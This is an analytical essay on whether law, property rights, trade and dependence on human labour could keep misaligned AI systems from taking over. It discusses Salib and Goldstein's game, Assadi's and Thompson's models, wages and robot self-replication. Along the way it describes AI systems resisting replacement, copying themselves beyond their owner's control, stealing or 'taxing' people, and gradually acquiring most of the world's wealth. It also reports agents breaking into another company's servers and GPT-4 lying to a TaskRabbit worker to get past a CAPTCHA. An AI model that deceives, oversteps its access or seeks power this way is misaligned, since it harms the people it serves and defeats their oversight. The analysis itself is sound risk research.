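A law does much less to deter offenders whom the courts cannot punish, and nobody can arrest or fine an AI agent. Breaking into another company's computers is a crime in the United States, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face anyway. The law can only put pressure on an agent's owner. This may work well as long as the owner controls the machine, because a company that expects to pay for the damage has a reason to prevent it.

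It works much less well against a machine that has copied itself to computers its owner does not know about. Such a machine may not need legal ownership either, because a program can hold the secret key to a cryptocurrency account, and whoever holds the key can spend what is in the account. A court may declare that the money belongs to somebody else, but the court then has to find someone who can hand it over.

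Salib and Goldstein dispute the claim that law makes no difference in such a conflict. They argue that law coordinates millions of people, including judges, police officers and suppliers, who would otherwise each have to decide how to treat a machine. On this view, the barrier can hold even if no machine respects the law, because machines need people who do. The barrier would weaken if machines came to need those people less.

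They see little use in threatening the machines themselves. Under present law, the worst people can do to a rogue AI system is delete it or change its goals, and companies already do this to systems that are merely out of date. The threat of punishment therefore gives a system that already expects deletion no extra reason to obey the law.

### Salib and Goldstein's game

Salib and Goldstein's more serious objection is that shutting machines out of the law may cause the conflict it should prevent. They have in mind AI systems that can plan strategically and are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their makers did not intend. These systems also have "moderate power": people cannot be sure of controlling them, but the systems cannot be sure of defeating people.

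The company that owns such a system has a strong reason to replace it. A system whose goals overlap with the company's by 40% is worth much less than one whose goals overlap by 80%. The system can foresee this and has a reason to resist replacement. The police and the government would take the owner's side, so resisting could mean fighting everyone.

Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a game between AI systems and people, in which each side can attack or ignore the other. An attack by people includes switching the systems off, retraining them or taking total control of them. An attack by AI systems is anything that would permanently stop people from pursuing their own goals. Each cell below lists the payoff to the AI systems first, then the payoff to people.

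| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI systems attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI systems ignore** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI systems get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If people ignore them, the systems get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring people. Attacking is better for the systems in both cases, and it is also better for people because the payoffs are symmetrical. As in the prisoner's dilemma, both sides therefore attack and end up with 2,000 between them, when they could have had 6,000 by ignoring each other.

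A right not to be deleted might be a remedy, but whether it works depends heavily on the numbers. In the paper's example, people still make the systems work for them but treat them well enough that the systems get 1,500 and people keep 3,500. The systems then do better by obeying than by fighting for 1,000, and people do better than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the systems alone. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999, however, people would have to give up more than 1,000 to keep the systems obedient. That would leave people with less than 2,999, so they would rather ignore the systems than honour the bargain. People would also have to give something up every day to respect such rights, so the systems would have good reason to expect people to withdraw them.

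Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, which companies already have. They have in mind ordinary deals, such as an AI system designing a vaccine in return for computing time. Each deal would leave both sides better off and be small enough for a court to enforce. They do not propose a treaty in which each side promises not to destroy the other, because after a breach there might be no court left to enforce it.

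In the model, a completed deal gives each side 3 and a successful attack gives the attacker 5,000, but the two sides can trade repeatedly and can attack only once. After 1,667 deals each has earned 5,001, more than a successful attack would have brought. Property rights are necessary because a machine gains nothing from a deal if its owner can take the proceeds. The right to sue for damage is necessary because someone who may lawfully destroy a machine can threaten it into accepting a deal. Once machines have something to lose, the law can also fine them or bar them from certain markets. These sanctions could be credible, meaning that the punisher would be better off carrying them out than withholding them.

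### How far the game supports rights for machines

The result depends heavily on the payoffs, as Salib and Goldstein admit. If a one-sided attack were worth only 2,500, each side would do best to ignore the other as long as it expected the same in return, and peace would be possible without any new rights. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve. The rights they propose make peace possible but don't remove the danger completely. Even with trade, a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by waiting, so mutual attack remains a stable outcome, and peace still requires the two sides to trust each other.

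The machine's patience matters more than Salib and Goldstein allow. They leave out discounting, the tendency to value a later gain less than the same gain now, and write that including it would generally just mean more rounds of trade. That is true only if the machine is very patient. If it values each deal at 0.999 times the one before, an endless series of deals is worth 3 ÷ (1 − 0.999) = 3,000, so no number of deals can reach 5,000. For the total to pass 5,000, that discount factor would have to be above 0.9994. At one deal a day, this means the machine must value a gain a year away at more than about 80% of the same gain today.

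The model also fixes an attacker's total at 5,000 no matter when it attacks, even after a thousand rounds of trade. A real machine might keep the 3,000 it had already earned and add the proceeds of the attack. The value of future trade would then be its reason for restraint, and that value could shrink if people had less and less to sell.

The agents of July 2026 do not fit the story especially well either, since some of them offered to end their own runs. But they were far less powerful than the systems in the model, and later systems may have a stronger tendency to keep themselves running.

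The most important reply is that rights would let machines become rich, and wealth could bring them the control that the barrier should deny them. Salib and Goldstein accept that a machine could spend lawful earnings on weapons, political influence or improvements to itself, but they argue that it would still prefer trade as long as it would lose more from a war than it gained. In one of their examples, war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can then expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than 40%.

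Salib and Goldstein argue that rights increase the danger only if they turn a machine of moderate power into one that has nothing to fear from people and nothing to gain from them. They would reduce this risk by attaching duties to the rights. Machines would have to disclose what they do, and could not invest in weapons or political influence, or improve themselves without human oversight. Salib and Goldstein would also deny machines any right to reproduce or to keep their affairs private. Denying the right to reproduce partly addresses Bryson's worry about copying.

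Their defence is mostly about whether a rich machine would attack, but such a machine might not need to. Suppose machines lawfully own 1% of the world's wealth, and their holdings grow by 15% a year while everyone else's grow by 3%. After about 42 years they would own half of all wealth without breaking a contract. If people could no longer take back control of the companies, land and computers they depended on, this would be a takeover. AI Frontiers also takes the danger seriously, though it notes that a sufficiently powerful machine might accumulate wealth even without legal status.

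Law has dealt before with owners that do not die. In medieval England the Church kept acquiring land and, unlike a family, could not die out. Edward I's Statute of Mortmain of 1279 forbade further transfers of land to it, but the Crown soon began granting exemptions, often for a fee. A government that drew much of its revenue from wealthy machines would be similarly tempted to excuse them from their duties.

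## Whether property and trade would keep machines in check

Many economists would expect rich machines to be good customers. Machines would want some of what people own or make, people would want what machines make, and both could do better by trading than by fighting. This would protect people only if they owned something machines wanted, and if machines did better by buying it than by taking it.

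### Who would own the companies and buy the goods

In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), the American blogger Scott Alexander imagined a company that makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its inventor with a design program, its workers with robots and its chief executive with a superintelligent program, each time to raise profits. An investment fund run by another program buys the company, and the batteries now go into trucks that carry raw materials instead of into family cars. If the same thing happened everywhere, companies run by machines would borrow from banks run by machines and sell to one another, and the economy could grow for centuries without serving anybody.

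Alexander's simplest example has two companies. One buys steel and makes mining robots, and the other buys mining robots and makes steel. They could keep trading until they had filled the universe with steel and robots that nobody wanted.

The economist Robert Murphy replied a month later in *No, Robot Overlords Will Not Take Over* (2016), written for the Foundation for Economic Education, an American free-market think tank. He argued that a perpetual exchange of steel for robots would break the laws of thermodynamics, because some material always goes to waste, and that it would earn no return, because a unit of steel would always have to be worth the same as a unit of robots.

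Neither of these points is very strong. Suppose a robot takes one tonne of steel to build and digs up enough ore for two tonnes before it wears out. The companies can then double their stock of robots with each generation, which is an excellent return. This growth breaks no law of physics as long as ore and energy come in from outside.

Murphy's argument about ownership is stronger. Robots need ore to multiply, and if people own the mines, the robots cannot get it without the owners' consent. He adds that market prices ultimately depend on what the final customer will pay. A bottler pays for grapes because drinkers pay for wine, and good vineyards are expensive for the same reason. On this view, a company must serve customers to survive, whoever or whatever runs it, and machines would control only what they had earned from the original human owners.

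Alexander had anticipated much of this. He accepted that the first companies must sell to people, that later ones must sell to those companies, and that people should always be the "stockholders of last resort". But he still worried that if a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from any human customer, and each layer serves the one before it slightly badly, the mine may end up serving nobody. If each layer were 99% faithful to the wishes of the one before it, for example, the hundredth would be only about 37% faithful to the customer's.

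Murphy's theory of prices works for any customer with money and wants, human or not. A machine that owned money and wanted more computers would be a final customer. Alexander gives the example of a philanthropist who sets up an automated charity for mathematical research. If the charity holds 0.1% of all money, it directs about 0.1% of the economy. That would be harmless, but by the same reasoning, machines that held 60% of all money would direct about 60% of the economy. Murphy shows that a market economy serves its owners, which is reassuring only if people remain the owners.

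He also assumes that machines would respect the owners' rights. When a reader of his blog asked what would happen if they did not, Murphy (2016), in *Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords*, answered that somebody might build a robot that went crazy and killed everyone, but he treated this as a separate danger. This is a fair reply to Alexander, whose two companies never steal anything, but it does not explain why a machine strong enough to steal would pay instead.

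### Whether machines would need property law themselves

The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that machines would need law to protect their dealings with one another from theft and fraud. If the same law covered people, a machine that broke it to rob them would weaken its own protection. Hanson compared living among far more capable machines to retiring abroad, where a pensioner needs the locals to respect her savings, even if they don't share her values or want her labour.

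In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson adds that interest rates have long been high, so modest savings could support many descendants if property stays secure. At 5% a year above inflation, $10,000 grows to about $1.3 million in a century. But if there is a 2% chance each year that somebody seizes everything, the chance of keeping the money for the whole century is about 13%. Hanson also grants that richer neighbours might outbid a family for scarce things such as a house with a sea view. But machines might also bid for the land and energy that the family needs for food and heating.

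*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, an early reply to Hanson, objected that people would gain far more from a machine that wanted them to be happy than from one that only traded with them. This is true, but people would need the law most if they had tried to build the first kind of machine and failed.

Guive Assadi makes a newer version of the argument in *The case for AI property rights* (2026). He estimates Alaska's wealth, excluding federal property, at roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could take it by amending the constitution, and Alaska could not stop them by force. He thinks they leave it alone mainly because seizing it would destroy trust in property rights everywhere. Similarly, a machine that saw other machines rob people would have reason to worry that its own property might be taken next, even if human labour had become worthless.

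The comparison with Alaska makes restraint look easier for machines than it would be. Divided among all other Americans, $1 trillion comes to about $3,000 each, which is a small gain for wrecking the economy. The first machines able to rob people would have far more to gain, because people currently own almost everything. That potential gain would shrink relative to the machines' own wealth only as they became rich.

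Assadi names three cases in which his argument would fail. One machine might become so powerful that no others could threaten it. Machines might coordinate so well that they no longer needed property rules, or they might agree on property rights for machines only. He puts the chance of a runaway improvement in AI software, which could produce a single dominant machine, at 5 to 10%.

The hardest possibility to dismiss is that only machines would have property rights. This idea is central to *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Machines might regard taking things from people the way people regard a farmer taking eggs from a hen, which nobody sees as a sign that he will rob his neighbours. Machines might also be able to inspect each other's minds,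 or jointly build another machine to enforce their agreements, and people would be bad at both. The supplement compares human ownership of a world full of superior machines to a city whose laws give mice most of the property. Few people would expect the mice to keep it, even though nobody can say exactly how they would lose it.

Assadi replies that neural networks, the kind of program behind current AI systems, are opaque even to themselves, and that one party could hide a back door in a jointly built enforcer. He also doubts that machines would unite against people after years of working alongside them in the same companies. A better-organised party does not always seize the property of a less organised one. Amazon, for example, does not confiscate the stock of a man selling ice cream on a beach.

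Amazon and the ice cream seller live under one legal system, though, and societies have often protected some people's property and not others'. In the American South before 1865, the law protected slaveholders' property and denied enslaved people any of their own, yet planters still borrowed and invested. Assadi argues that the expulsion of the Cherokees from their land in the 1830s was damaging because it made other tribes less willing to negotiate. But it did not make the settlers doubt their own titles. OpenAI's agents made a similar distinction in July 2026, when they appointed owners for the resources on their message board and broke into another company's servers. This was a few days' behaviour during a test, so it is weak evidence about lasting institutions, but the agents clearly did not respect outsiders' claims as they did each other's.

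### Thompson's model

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Henry Thompson (2026) of the University of Mississippi presents an economic model that does not rely on machines respecting the law. Thompson assumes a superintelligence, meaning an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. It is misaligned and gives no weight to human welfare. Its goal is to make paperclips, which requires zinc that people own. Thompson then makes people weaker in each successive case and asks when the machine would still hold back.

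**Credible sanctions.** At first, people can punish the machine, for example by limiting its electricity or computing power. The machine decides whether to buy the zinc or steal it, and people then decide whether to punish a theft. Suppose that a theft would cost them $30 million, and that recovering the zinc and punishing the machine would cost $4 million. They would punish the theft, and since the machine can foresee this, it buys the zinc. If the theft would cost them only $3 million, they would let it pass because punishment would cost more, so the machine steals the zinc.

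Thompson accepts that people might tolerate some thefts, as societies tolerate some crime. But this version of the model contains only one theft, and a real machine could take $3 million ten times. People would then have to punish the first theft at a loss to discourage the other nine.

**Rival superintelligences.** In the next case, the machine is too strong to punish, but equally strong rivals control other areas. If the local machine takes everything, people move some of their production to a rival that takes less. The machine can avoid this by "skimming", or taking a moderate amount each period and leaving people enough that they stay. Thompson calls the result a "market for theft".

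People who leave can take their skills and some of their equipment, but not the mine. The protection also disappears if the rivals agree not to compete or have no use for the people who arrive.

**A single ruler.** For the case where there is nowhere to go, Thompson relies on an idea from the economist Mancur Olson. A bandit passing through takes everything, but one who settles down does better to take a regular share, because his victims will keep producing and he can collect again next year. Thompson calls this share a tax, although people get nothing in return.

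Let S be what the ruler gets by stealing everything once, T what it gets in each period by taxing, and s what it can take in each later period after a theft, when people have little reason to produce. The ruler's discount factor, δ, measures its patience on a scale from 0 to 1. Taxing forever is worth T ÷ (1 − δ) to the ruler. Stealing is worth S at once, plus s in every later period, which comes to S + δs ÷ (1 − δ). The ruler therefore prefers to tax if

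δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The left side is the discounted loss of output in the next period, and the right side is the extra gain from stealing now. If S is 100, T is 20 and s is 5, the ruler taxes as long as δ is at least 80/95, or about 0.84. If δ is 0.9, taxing is worth 200 and stealing 145. The same condition determines whether a machine with rivals skims or steals.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan and can back itself up. But patience also depends on how secure the ruler feels. If it sees a 20% chance in each period that somebody will overthrow it, it cannot value the next period's income at more than 0.8 times the same income now, and with the numbers above, it would steal. On this model, a ruler that nobody can threaten would be easier to live under than one that people might still remove.

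Some safety researchers want to build machines that care only about the near future, because such machines would have less reason to seek power or resist being switched off. Thompson also warns AI developers that if such a machine became powerful anyway, it would be more inclined to take everything at once.

Even the favourable outcome here is a takeover, because people cannot remove the ruler and it takes what it likes from them in every period. It never buys the zinc, because Thompson assumes that taxing and stealing are both more profitable than trade. He suggests that the ruler might promise to limit its taxes so that people would produce more, but nobody could make it keep the promise. In the cases of the rivals and the single ruler, the model covers only how machines would treat people after gaining control, not whether trade could stop them from gaining it.

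In the last case, a machine has only one chance to deal with people, so it would lose no future taxes by stealing from them. Thompson borrows the solution from a study of bandits and traders in precolonial west central Africa. People produce only what they need for themselves, which leaves almost nothing to steal. If the machine wants more zinc, it has to pay in advance and wait for people to make it.

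The machine can also ignore people and spend its time on something else. If the zinc is worth 50 to the machine and its best alternative is worth 40, the machine pays in advance as long as it values zinc delivered later at least 0.8 times (40/50) as much as zinc delivered now. People deliver the zinc because otherwise the machine would take what little they had.

This is ingenious, but it protects only things that do not exist yet, not land, power stations or zinc in the ground. Everyone would also have to stop producing a surplus, since anyone who continued would give the machine something to steal. And a machine strong enough to take everything might be able to force people to work.

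Thompson considers forced labour in his conclusion and argues that a patient slave-owner would feed and educate its workers and treat their illnesses, because healthy workers produce more. The history of slavery supports this only where workers were expensive to replace. On many Caribbean sugar plantations in the eighteenth century, more enslaved people died than were born, and the owners bought new captives from Africa.

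### A ruler that can replace people

Thompson concludes from these cases that the worst outcome, in which the machine takes everything, requires three conditions at once: people cannot impose credible sanctions, they have no way out, and the machine is short-sighted.

This depends on an assumption about s, the ruler's income after it has stolen everything. Thompson assumes that s is lower than the income from taxing, because people produce the zinc and would stop after the theft. But a ruler that had seized the mines and factories might run them with machines and earn, say, 30 in each later period instead of 5. Thompson's assumptions exclude this case, so the calculation is this reference's own.

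| Discount factor (δ) | Taxing forever | Stealing, then 5 a period | Stealing, then 30 a period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 105 | 130 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 120 | 220 |
| 0.9 | 200 | 145 | 370 |
| 0.99 | 2,000 | 595 | 3,070 |

A ruler that earns 5 per period after stealing prefers to tax if it is patient enough. If it earns 30, it prefers to steal at every discount factor, because it gets 100 instead of 20 in the first period and 30 instead of 20 in each later period. Greater patience increases the advantage of stealing, from 90 at a discount factor of 0.5 to 1,070 at 0.99. The worst outcome then requires only that people have no credible sanctions and no way to escape.

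This can happen once the replacements earn the ruler as much as it could collect in taxes, even if they are no better than people. As their earnings approach that point, the ruler must be much more patient to prefer taxes. If it would earn 15 after stealing, it prefers taxes only when δ is at least 0.94, and if it would earn 19, only when δ is at least 0.99. A ruler could also switch later, taxing people for twenty years while it built their replacements and taking the rest when the replacements were ready.

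The calculation assumes that the ruler needs people's assets to earn the 30. If it could earn as much from land and mines elsewhere, it might leave people's assets alone and keep taxing them, earning 50 in all. So the danger is greatest if machines can do without human work but still need the land, energy and materials that people hold.

Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient machine, which he says would have little reason to steal. He adds that it might harm people as a side effect, for instance through pollution, but that they could perhaps pay it to stop. However, a machine that needs no human labour could still want more land, and people could pay it only with something it valued and could not simply take.

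### Why gains from trade do not guarantee a living

Thompson expects human work to stay valuable because of comparative advantage. A party has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less than the other party would by doing it, even if the other party does it better. A superintelligence might mine zinc better than any person, but mining would take time it could spend designing spacecraft. People have less valuable uses for their time, so it makes sense to leave the mining to them.

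The online essay *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* uses deliberately unrealistic numbers to show how a person and an AI system could both gain from trade, even if the AI system is better at everything. The person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make a hamburger and the same to make a cat video. The AI system needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and trades it for two hamburgers, the person gets the hamburgers for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the AI system gets the video for 10 joules instead of 20.

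But the person's earnings in this example are also limited. The AI system can make a video itself with 20 joules, the same energy it needs to make four hamburgers, so it will never trade more than four hamburgers for a video. With the 10,000 joules the person uses to make one video, it could make 500 videos or 2,000 hamburgers. Anyone who owns that much energy should therefore sell it instead of making videos. If people have to buy the energy on the same market, they would lose money by working, because a video is worth at most 20 joules, or 0.2% of the energy they use to make it.

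According to the theory, trade leaves both parties at least as well off as they would be on their own. This protects people who own a farm and can live off it, but it offers little protection to people who own nothing, because they could not survive alone.

Murphy (2015) argued that a superintelligence would find slavery more useful than genocide, and a system of property and self-ownership more useful than slavery. He asked whether it had ever occurred to anyone to wipe out all the horses to stop them from using up the Earth's resources. Nobody set out to do so, but the number of horses in the United States fell from more than 20 million in the 1910s to fewer than 5 million by 1960, as tractors and trucks did the work for less. Horses could still pull a cart, and in theory they still had a comparative advantage in something, but their owners stopped breeding them because the work no longer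 paid for the feed. Unlike horses, people can own property, vote and go to court, but comparative advantage does not give them these rights.

Yudkowsky makes the broadest form of the objection, arguing that comparative advantage assumes both parties survive and keep their resources. It does not imply that a conqueror gains more by trading with people than by taking their land. A superintelligence would have a purely economic reason to leave people their sunlight only if they could use it to produce more of what the superintelligence wants than it could produce itself, which he thinks would be very odd.

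Some optimists reply that the solar system is large enough for everyone. Yudkowsky points out that a very rich man does not hand a stranger $77 just because he would never miss it. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a machine that collected the rest would lose almost nothing by sparing the planet. Yudkowsky argues that it would still need a reason to accept even that small loss.

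This is a good answer to anyone who relies on the size of the solar system alone. But it holds only if the machine always wants more and has no concern for people at all. Sparing people would take so few resources that even a very slight preference for keeping them alive would be enough to save them, as would a slight risk that they could do serious damage in a fight. Yudkowsky does not expect developers to be able to instil even that preference, and economic theory cannot settle whether they will.

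### What economists expect of wages

Recent research in economics is mostly about pay rather than theft. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning that computers can do all economically valuable work if there are enough of them. He divides work into "bottleneck" tasks, without which growth would slow, and "supplementary" tasks, which growth can do without. As computing power expands, computers take over all the bottleneck tasks, but people may keep some of the supplementary ones.

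In his model, wages approach what the computing power needed to reproduce the work could earn elsewhere (its opportunity cost). If computers could do an hour of bookkeeping with capacity that rents for $2, no employer would pay a bookkeeper more than $2 for long. If research on nuclear fusion pushed that rent to $60, the bookkeeper could earn up to $60. Human pay would therefore depend on how scarce computing power was and on what else machines could do with it.

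Restrepo expects wages to stay positive and, on average, to be higher than before AGI. Fortune (2026) quotes his argument that AGI "does not render human skills obsolete; it revalues them". But he finds that workers' share of income falls towards zero. If total wages stayed at $50 trillion a year while the economy grew from $100 trillion to $10,000 trillion, workers' share would fall from 50% to 0.5%. Workers would be no poorer as long as prices did not rise, but nearly all income would go to others.

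In the podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin describe the model as one way to formalise the argument that a superintelligence would trade with people because it would have better things to do than their work, just as people might trade with ants. The model supports that argument within a market where everyone keeps what they earn. Even if the average wage rose above today's, machines could still outbid the lowest-paid people for land and energy.

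Restrepo's prediction depends on how much computing power each kind of work takes to automate. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes his assumption that the amount is the same for every kind of task. Mathematics and logic take fairly little, but things that people do without thinking, such as walking through a crowded kitchen or handling a wet plate, take an enormous amount. If essential physical work takes enough computing power to automate, people could go on doing it for a long time, and workers would keep a share of income above zero. This could last forever only if machines were never able to do the work or computing power had a limit.

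*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) is more pessimistic. It predicts that people will remain useful for checking the work of AI agents, especially where that requires physical experience, and for dealing with situations so new that nobody can put probabilities on them. But it calls this advantage "strictly provisional", because better simulations of the physical world could give machines the same judgement. If they did, Thompson's ruler would earn more after a theft as time passed, and so would be more tempted to steal.

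The Harvard economist Richard Freeman argues instead that people should own the machines. In *Who owns the robots rules the world*, he accepts that comparative advantage will leave people something to do, but warns that machines could take the good jobs and leave them the badly paid ones. He asks readers to imagine a robot that can do their job and earn their salary. If they own it, they keep the income and gain free time, but if somebody else owns it, they lose the job and look for another at lower pay. Between 1990 and 2009, the share of national income going to wages and benefits rather than capital had already fallen in 26 of 30 developed countries. Freeman recommends spreading ownership through pension funds, profit-sharing and employee shares.

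That remedy conflicts with the proposal by Assadi, and by Salib and Goldstein, to let machines own property and keep what they earn. A machine with those rights would be a poor investment, because its owner could no longer simply collect its wages. In the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (AXRP, 2026), the host Daniel Filan asks what people would own once machines did nearly all the work and no longer belonged to anyone. He suggests people might live off land or companies, and Assadi agrees. But the poorer half of the world's adults own about 2% of its wealth, so most of them would have little to live off.

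## Machines' dependence on human power, parts and labour

People who own very little may still be hard to replace, because machines need people to keep them running. Butler made this point about steam engines in 1863, and it applies equally to the computers that run AI systems. If machines cannot run without people, they have a strong reason not to kill people, but it is much less clear that they have a reason not to rule them.

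### What a data centre needs

AI systems run in data centres, warehouses full of computers that need electricity and cooling around the clock. A large one might draw 100 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 homes. If the grid fails, batteries take over for a few minutes while diesel generators start, and the generators typically have enough fuel for a day or two. Nearly all the electricity turns into heat, so if the cooling stops, the computers have to slow down or shut off within minutes. In November 2025 a cooling failure at a data centre near Chicago stopped trading on the CME futures exchanges for about ten hours.

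Software handles much of the routine control, but people do most of the physical work.

| What the centre needs | What software does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Balances supply and demand, switches to batteries | Deliver fuel, repair lines, replace transformers |
| Cooling | Adjusts pumps, fans and valves | Fix leaks, replace pumps, treat the water |
| Working servers | Spots faults, moves jobs to other servers | Take out failed parts and fit new ones |
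| Network connections | Reroutes traffic | Splice broken cables on land and at sea |
| New chips | Helps design them, runs much of the factory | Build and service the factory, supply its materials |

The last row involves the longest supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. It prints them with machines that only the Dutch company ASML knows how to build. The most advanced of these machines have about 100,000 parts each.

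Chips also fail, though slowly. In 2024 Meta described a 54-day stretch of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips. Unexpected faults, most of them in the hardware, interrupted the work 419 times, or about once every three hours. Software dealt with nearly all of the interruptions, and only three needed much help from staff. But software can only restart a job on other chips, and people still have to remove the dead ones. About 200 of the faults were in the chips or their memory. Even if each of these had permanently ruined a chip, which is unlikely, Meta would have lost about 8% of its chips a year, and half would still have been working after eight years.

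A machine cut off from people would usually lose its electricity long before it ran out of chips. A gas-fired power station needs fuel every day, while a solar farm with batteries can run much longer unattended. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total, and expected them to use about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030.

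### Lee's infinite regress

Sceptics conclude that a machine that destroyed or alienated the people who supply it would soon stop working. In a 2014 article on the news site Vox, the American journalist Timothy B. Lee gave this as one of five reasons not to fear a world ruled by machines. Electronic Design's *Robots will not achieve world domination* (2014) summarises and quotes the article. Lee thought machines would probably go on depending on people for energy, raw materials and repair. He conceded that robots might one day maintain other machines and each other, but saw "a problem of infinite regress". Robots able to build, fix and supply every machine in the world would be extremely complex, so they would need still more robots to service them. Evolution avoided this problem by starting with the cell, a fairly simple unit that copies itself, and Lee pointed out that robots have nothing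 like it.

The regress is not infinite, because robots could repair one another, just as a town's doctors can treat one another when they fall ill. No single robot would have to be able to copy itself. A group of machines could sustain itself if its members could together make every part that any of them needed.

Lee's point about complexity is stronger. The group would need machines that mine copper, refine silicon, make bearings and lay cables. If it lacked one essential skill, everything else would eventually stop.

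In a later essay for his newsletter, Understanding AI, Lee put more weight on manual skill. He wrote that there were few if any robots with the dexterity to repair overhead power lines or underground cables, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. A few driverless trucks have since carried freight in Texas, but the repairs have proved harder to automate.

### What robots can do by themselves

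Factories had about 4.7 million industrial robots in use at the end of 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, 9% more than a year earlier. At that rate the number would have passed 5 million in 2025. Many of these robots are arms bolted to the floor, so they cannot do jobs such as climbing a pylon.

Humanoid robots would suit such repairs better, because people designed pylons and server rooms for human bodies. But there are far fewer humanoids. Market researchers' estimates of 2025 shipments range from about 13,000 to 18,000, several times the 2024 figure.

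Humanoid robots can still do only a narrow range of tasks. At a BMW plant in South Carolina, robots from the American company Figure spent much of 2025 placing sheet-metal parts for welding. UBTech, a Chinese manufacturer, has shown a humanoid that changes its own battery. But when the robotics company 1X started taking orders for a $20,000 household robot in October 2025, it planned to have remote human operators guide the robot through chores it had not learned.

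Robots' hands are a large part of the difficulty in replacing human labour. Krüger and Dolriis (2018), in *Five reasons why robots won't take over the world*, described the hands of working robots as clumsy and the better ones in laboratories as too fragile. No sensor matched human skin, they wrote, and children take years to learn to handle objects, in ways that nobody fully understands. Their own project, which designed robots for care homes, avoided these problems by choosing simple jobs such as moving laundry. They expected robots to take at least two decades to become human-like. Sexton (2025), in *Are Robots the New Chatbots?*, still found robotics developing more gradually than chatbots, despite considerable investment.

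Machines' dependence on people could also shrink faster than the number of robots suggests, because a robot can gain new skills without new hardware. RAND, an American research organisation, warns that millions of robots could one day be "a software update away" from embodying hostile AI. This would matter most for robots with good hands, which are still missing.

### Robots that build robots

This dependence could end if robots could make and maintain other robots, as well as the mines, power stations and factories that supply them. The Japanese company Fanuc has already used robots to assemble robots for more than twenty years, in a factory that can reportedly run for weeks without anyone present, though people supply the parts.

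If the number of robots doubles at regular intervals, then

N(t) = N(0) × 2^(t/d),

where N(0) is the number at the start, N(t) is the number after t years, and d is the doubling time in years. Growing from 5 million to 5 billion, a thousandfold increase, takes about ten doublings. That is ten years if d is one year and twenty if d is two. At the 9% growth of 2024, d is about eight years, and the same increase would take about eighty.

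The starting number matters much less than d. Today's industrial robots cannot do most of the necessary work, so 20,000 capable humanoids might be a fairer starting number. Reaching 5 billion would then take about eighteen doublings instead of ten.

The value of d depends on how much work it takes to make a robot. Suppose each robot works 6,000 hours a year and spends 2,000 of them maintaining itself and its equipment. If a new robot takes 4,000 hours to make, including the mining, refining and factory work, each robot can make one copy a year and d is one year. If it takes 8,000 hours, d is two years. If maintenance takes all 6,000 hours, the population never grows. Robots that wear out quickly make all of these figures worse.

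Published estimates of d tend to be low. Researchers at Forethought, a British research group, argued in 2025 that fully automated industry could copy itself about once a year using current physical technology, if AI did all the mental work. A 1980 NASA study proposed a 100-tonne factory on the Moon that would also copy itself in a year.

Industry has occasionally grown that fast. The United States made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, four doublings in four years. But it did so largely by converting car plants, which are limited in number, and hiring millions of workers.

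Several bottlenecks could make d longer:

- **Electricity.** Five billion robots drawing 500 watts each would use 2.5 terawatts, about 70% of what the world generates now.
- **Chips.** A new chip factory usually takes two years or more to build, and its equipment comes from a handful of suppliers.
- **Motors.** Most compact electric motors use rare-earth magnets, and China makes about nine tenths of these.
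- **Testing.** In a discussion under another of Lee's essays in Understanding AI, one participant argued that a million AI systems could design a rocket very quickly, but somebody would still have to build and test it. Another replied that engineers put up new skyscrapers without testing prototypes, because they already have enough data.

A few missing parts could hold up the production of whole machines. The Moon factory was to import a small share of its parts from Earth, including computer chips. If a humanoid robot had 2,000 parts and machines could make 99% of them, people would still have to supply 20 parts per robot, or 100 billion parts for 5 billion robots. Whoever made those parts could slow or stop the growth in the number of robots.

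One reader of Lee's essay proposed deliberately keeping machines dependent on humans by banning robots that can do physical work only humans can do now. The reader accepted that the ban would be very costly and would have to hold worldwide. Another critic of Lee's called keeping AI out of the physical world a roadblock to progress.

### Paying or persuading people

A machine may not need robots if people will do the work for it. A reader commenting on Lee's later essay pointed out that anyone can earn money at a remote job and use it to hire people in cities they will never visit. The reader argued that an AI system could do the same, or could blackmail someone whose email it had broken into.

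AI systems have already recruited people for small tasks. In 2023, testers at the organisation that later became METR had GPT-4 try to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out programs. With some help from the testers, it asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to solve the puzzle. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have poor eyesight. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents offer people money for physical tasks. Reporters who tried it early on found little real work, and some of the jobs were publicity for AI companies. These tasks are far simpler than running a power station, but they show that software can hire somebody who does not know, or does not mind, who the employer is.

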